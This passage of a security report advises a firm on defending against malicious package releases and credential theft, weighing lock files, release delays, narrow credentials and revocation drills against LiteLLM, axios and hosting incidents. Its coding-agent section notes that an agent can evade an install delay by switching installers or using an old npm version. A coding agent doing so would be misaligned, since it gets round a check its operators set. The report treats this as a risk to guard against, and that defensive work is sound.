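4. Marlow installs that one version the same day, with its hash, and leaves every other package as it is.
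5. If installation takes longer, Marlow restricts access to the affected service until the fix is in place.

Under this rule, PHP would have qualified for an exception immediately, while a routine update to LiteLLM would have waited. Semgrep lets its developers make exceptions themselves, which is reasonable if the firm keeps a record of them.

The rule can't help before a fix exists. A company that patched PHP within the hour had still been exposed since at least 17 October. InfoQ reports that many operators also spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had arrived. With an inventory, they would already have known whether they ran PHP. Whittaker reports that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

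Enterprises may have less and less time to patch. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can now use a public fix to work out immediately how to exploit the flaw. It has therefore opened a private registry where customers get fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does. This helps customers who install the fixes promptly, but anyone without access waits longer.

### Who installs first

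Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that delaying updates works only because other people don't delay theirs. Those people install the new version first, some get hacked, and the registry removes the package before the cautious users' waiting period ends. Paterson argues that if everybody waited a week, everybody would install the malware a week later.

The usual reply is that automated scanners find most malicious releases, and they check new releases without waiting for the cooldown to end. A commenter in the Lobsters discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* adds that the cooldown also gives maintainers time to notice that someone has stolen their credentials.

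The evidence only partly supports the reply. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious axios package within six minutes, but people discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because an early user's computer ran out of memory. If everyone had waited to install it, a scanner or a maintainer would probably still have caught that release within the week because it contained obvious malware, but they might have missed a subtler one.

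Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds back new versions. This would protect people who have never heard of release delays, and scanners could examine each version before anyone installed it. The registry would also need a way to let urgent fixes through. Until registries do this, Marlow gains nothing by installing new versions before others do. Only about one in eleven of the projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study used a delay, so there are still plenty of early users.

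### Registries, install scripts and agents

An internal registry is a company's own store of packages. Marlow's installers would fetch only from there, and someone would decide which versions to copy from npm or PyPI. This lets a large company enforce a delay in one place instead of in hundreds of projects. The registry costs money to run, developers have to wait for approvals, and an intruder who gets into it can reach every application. It also fails if it automatically copies every new public version, as some do. Semgrep exempts its internal registry from the delay, but warns against the exemption when the registry also mirrors public packages.

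Blocking install scripts would have stopped the axios attack but not the two attacks on LiteLLM, which didn't use install scripts. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, so a company has to keep a list of exceptions.

Coding agents need a further check because they can add packages that nobody asked for. The harness can pause for a person's approval before each installation. A reviewer might catch an invented name or an unfamiliar registry, but would probably have approved LiteLLM or axios on the day of the attack because the names were genuine. People who receive fifty requests a day also tend to stop reading them.

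It is better to let agents install anything already in the lock file and have them ask only about new packages. A delay in npm's settings applies whoever types the command, so ActiveState overstates its point when it argues that the delay doesn't bind an agent. But an agent can avoid the delay by using another installer or an old version of npm that doesn't support it. Semgrep therefore sets a minimum installer version in each project and includes the delay in its standing instructions to Claude.

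### Credentials that open little and expire soon

A malicious package can use whatever credentials it finds, so Marlow should leave it as few as possible. An application can request a key that works for an hour and gives access only to what the job requires, instead of storing a permanent one. In Case A, one of the thefts that Wiz tracked, the thief ran models in bulk four days after first testing the key, by which time a one-hour key would have expired.

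Credential expiry doesn't help while the malware is still running. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October release of LiteLLM also collected the temporary credentials that a cloud company issues to each machine. Malware that can collect these once can collect their replacements an hour later, so what a credential gives access to matters as much as how long it lasts.

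*Breaking LiteLLM* (Shriki, 2026) gives enterprises a reason to be especially strict with gateways. Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. It also found flaws that could let an intruder take full control of the machine running the gateway and steal its cloud credentials. The theft leaves the company with a large bill if the credentials allow only calls to models, but the company may also lose its customer records if they open its storage too.

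Setting this up takes engineering time, and permissions that are too narrow cause failures when a rarely used feature needs access they don't grant. Applications also come to depend on the service that issues the keys, and stop working when it does.

Marlow should also build its software in one cloud account and run it in another, with no credential that gives full access to both. That way, a thief who gets into the build account can't read the customer database directly. But the pipeline must still deliver new versions, so whoever controls it can deliver a harmful one.

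The same separation is useful inside a pipeline. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to run LiteLLM's unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. If LiteLLM had done this earlier, the compromised scanner couldn't have read the publishing credentials. Neither these barriers nor a physical key for each release would have stopped the October attacker, who had an owner's token and could have used it to switch them off.

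### Restricted outbound connections

Malware has to send stolen data off the machine, so an enterprise can limit the harm by restricting where its applications can connect. Marlow's application needs to reach only a database, a gateway and a few other services, so its network can refuse every other destination. In both attacks on LiteLLM, the malware sent the stolen data to an address resembling the company's own. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked both transfers. Blocking only known malicious addresses probably wouldn't have worked, at least in March, because the attackers had registered the address just the day before.

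The list needs maintenance, and a missing entry can stop the application from working. The method is easiest to apply on live servers and hardest on laptops and build machines, which legitimately need to download from many places. An attacker can also send data out through a permitted service, such as a storage bucket at the same cloud company. Restrictions on Marlow's network don't stop an attacker from stealing data directly from a vendor.

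### Spending caps and shorter memories

A spending cap limits the bill from a stolen key but may also stop Marlow's own assistant. An alert at $100 a day, half the $200 cap, would make that less likely. The alert would also catch expensive mistakes, such as LiteLLM's bug in July. The answers were still correct then, so customers could notice the bug only from their bills and caching statistics.

Short retention helps with Marlow's own prompt logs as much as with the provider's. If Marlow keeps its logs for a week instead of a year, they contain about 7,000 customer emails instead of 365,000. Logs can also contain credentials. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that a fault in one feature could write users' keys to its logs in readable form and pass them to monitoring tools. Anyone who could read those logs could then use the keys.

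Short retention periods make old complaints harder to investigate, and the law requires companies to keep some records for years. Companies can also miss data they meant to delete, because deleting the original doesn't delete the backups. Marlow can check for this by picking a customer whose data it should have deleted and searching everywhere for that customer's name, including at its vendors.

### Rehearsed revocation

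Most companies say they can replace their keys quickly, but few have tried. In a rehearsal, Marlow would pick a credential, treat it as stolen, and time how long it took to issue a new one, update every application that used the old one, and confirm that the old one no longer worked. The first attempt will probably break something, so it is better to rehearse at a quiet time than to try it first during an attack.

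An enterprise should practise revoking keys and end the exercise by trying to use the old key, because LiteLLM listed its master key for revocation in May but never revoked it. In October, LiteLLM's harmful container images stayed public for almost an hour after PyPI had quarantined the package, because the people with access to the images were asleep. At least two people in different households should therefore be able to do each emergency task.

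The order of the steps also matters. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises victims to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the package, because installing a clean version over them isn't enough. Anyone who replaces the keys first may expose the new ones to malware that is still running. Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM removed every member but one from its GitHub organisation and assumed the attacker had every credential the company owned. Such measures stop normal work, but they are the safest choice when nobody knows what the attacker has.

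Revocation protects whatever the thief hasn't used yet. It can't recover data that has already left.

### Five incidents against the measures

Three of the incidents in the table are malicious package releases, and two are break-ins at companies that held their customers' data or keys. The table is written from the position of a customer, meaning a company that used LiteLLM or axios, Notion as a customer of Fireworks, or a company that hosted its application on Railway. It assumes that the customer had only the one measure being assessed, that it worked properly, and that nobody was updating the lock file during the attack.

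| Measure | LiteLLM, March | axios, March | LiteLLM, October | Fireworks and Notion | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file and fixed image hashes | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-week release delay | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented, except for container images | Nothing | Nothing |
| Internal registry with approved versions only | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing |
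| Blocked install scripts | Nothing | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Approval before agents install | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Separate build and production accounts | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Nothing | Nothing |
| Restricted outbound connections | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Nothing | Nothing |
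| Spending caps | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Nothing | Reduced |
| Less stored data | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Reduced |
| Rehearsed revocation | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

Some of the entries marked "reduced" reflect only a modest reduction. Expiring keys would have helped in the Notion case only because people had pasted keys into their chats, and a spending cap limits only the AI bill. Approval for agents scores badly because it addresses invented names and untrusted registries, which played no part in these five attacks.

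Lock files and delays before installing new package versions take little work and would have prevented all three package attacks, so they belong near the top of any list. They have no effect on a break-in at a host, where only narrow credentials, spending caps, short retention and quick revocation help. The order below is a judgement that weighs these benefits against the work involved, since nobody has measured how much each measure reduces losses.

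| Order | Small organisation | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock file with a one-week delay | Short-lived, narrow credentials |
| 2 | Less stored data | Lock files and a one-week delay, enforced through an internal registry |
| 3 | Spending caps | Separate build and production accounts |
| 4 | Narrow credentials | Less stored data |
| 5 | Rehearsed revocation | Rehearsed revocation |
| 6 | Blocked install scripts | Restricted outbound connections |
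| 7 | Approval before agents install | Spending caps |
| 8 | Separate build and production accounts | Blocked install scripts |
| 9 | Restricted outbound connections | Approval before agents install |

A small firm can do the first three measures in an afternoon and probably shouldn't run an internal registry. A large company should also switch on the delay first because it is quick, even though narrowing credentials matters more. With hundreds of applications, some team will always have an outdated installer or an unapproved exception, and the credentials on that team's machines determine how much the company loses.

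A firm whose staff only use a finished chat product has no packages of its own to pin. It should first delete old conversations and files, then remove connected applications that nobody uses.
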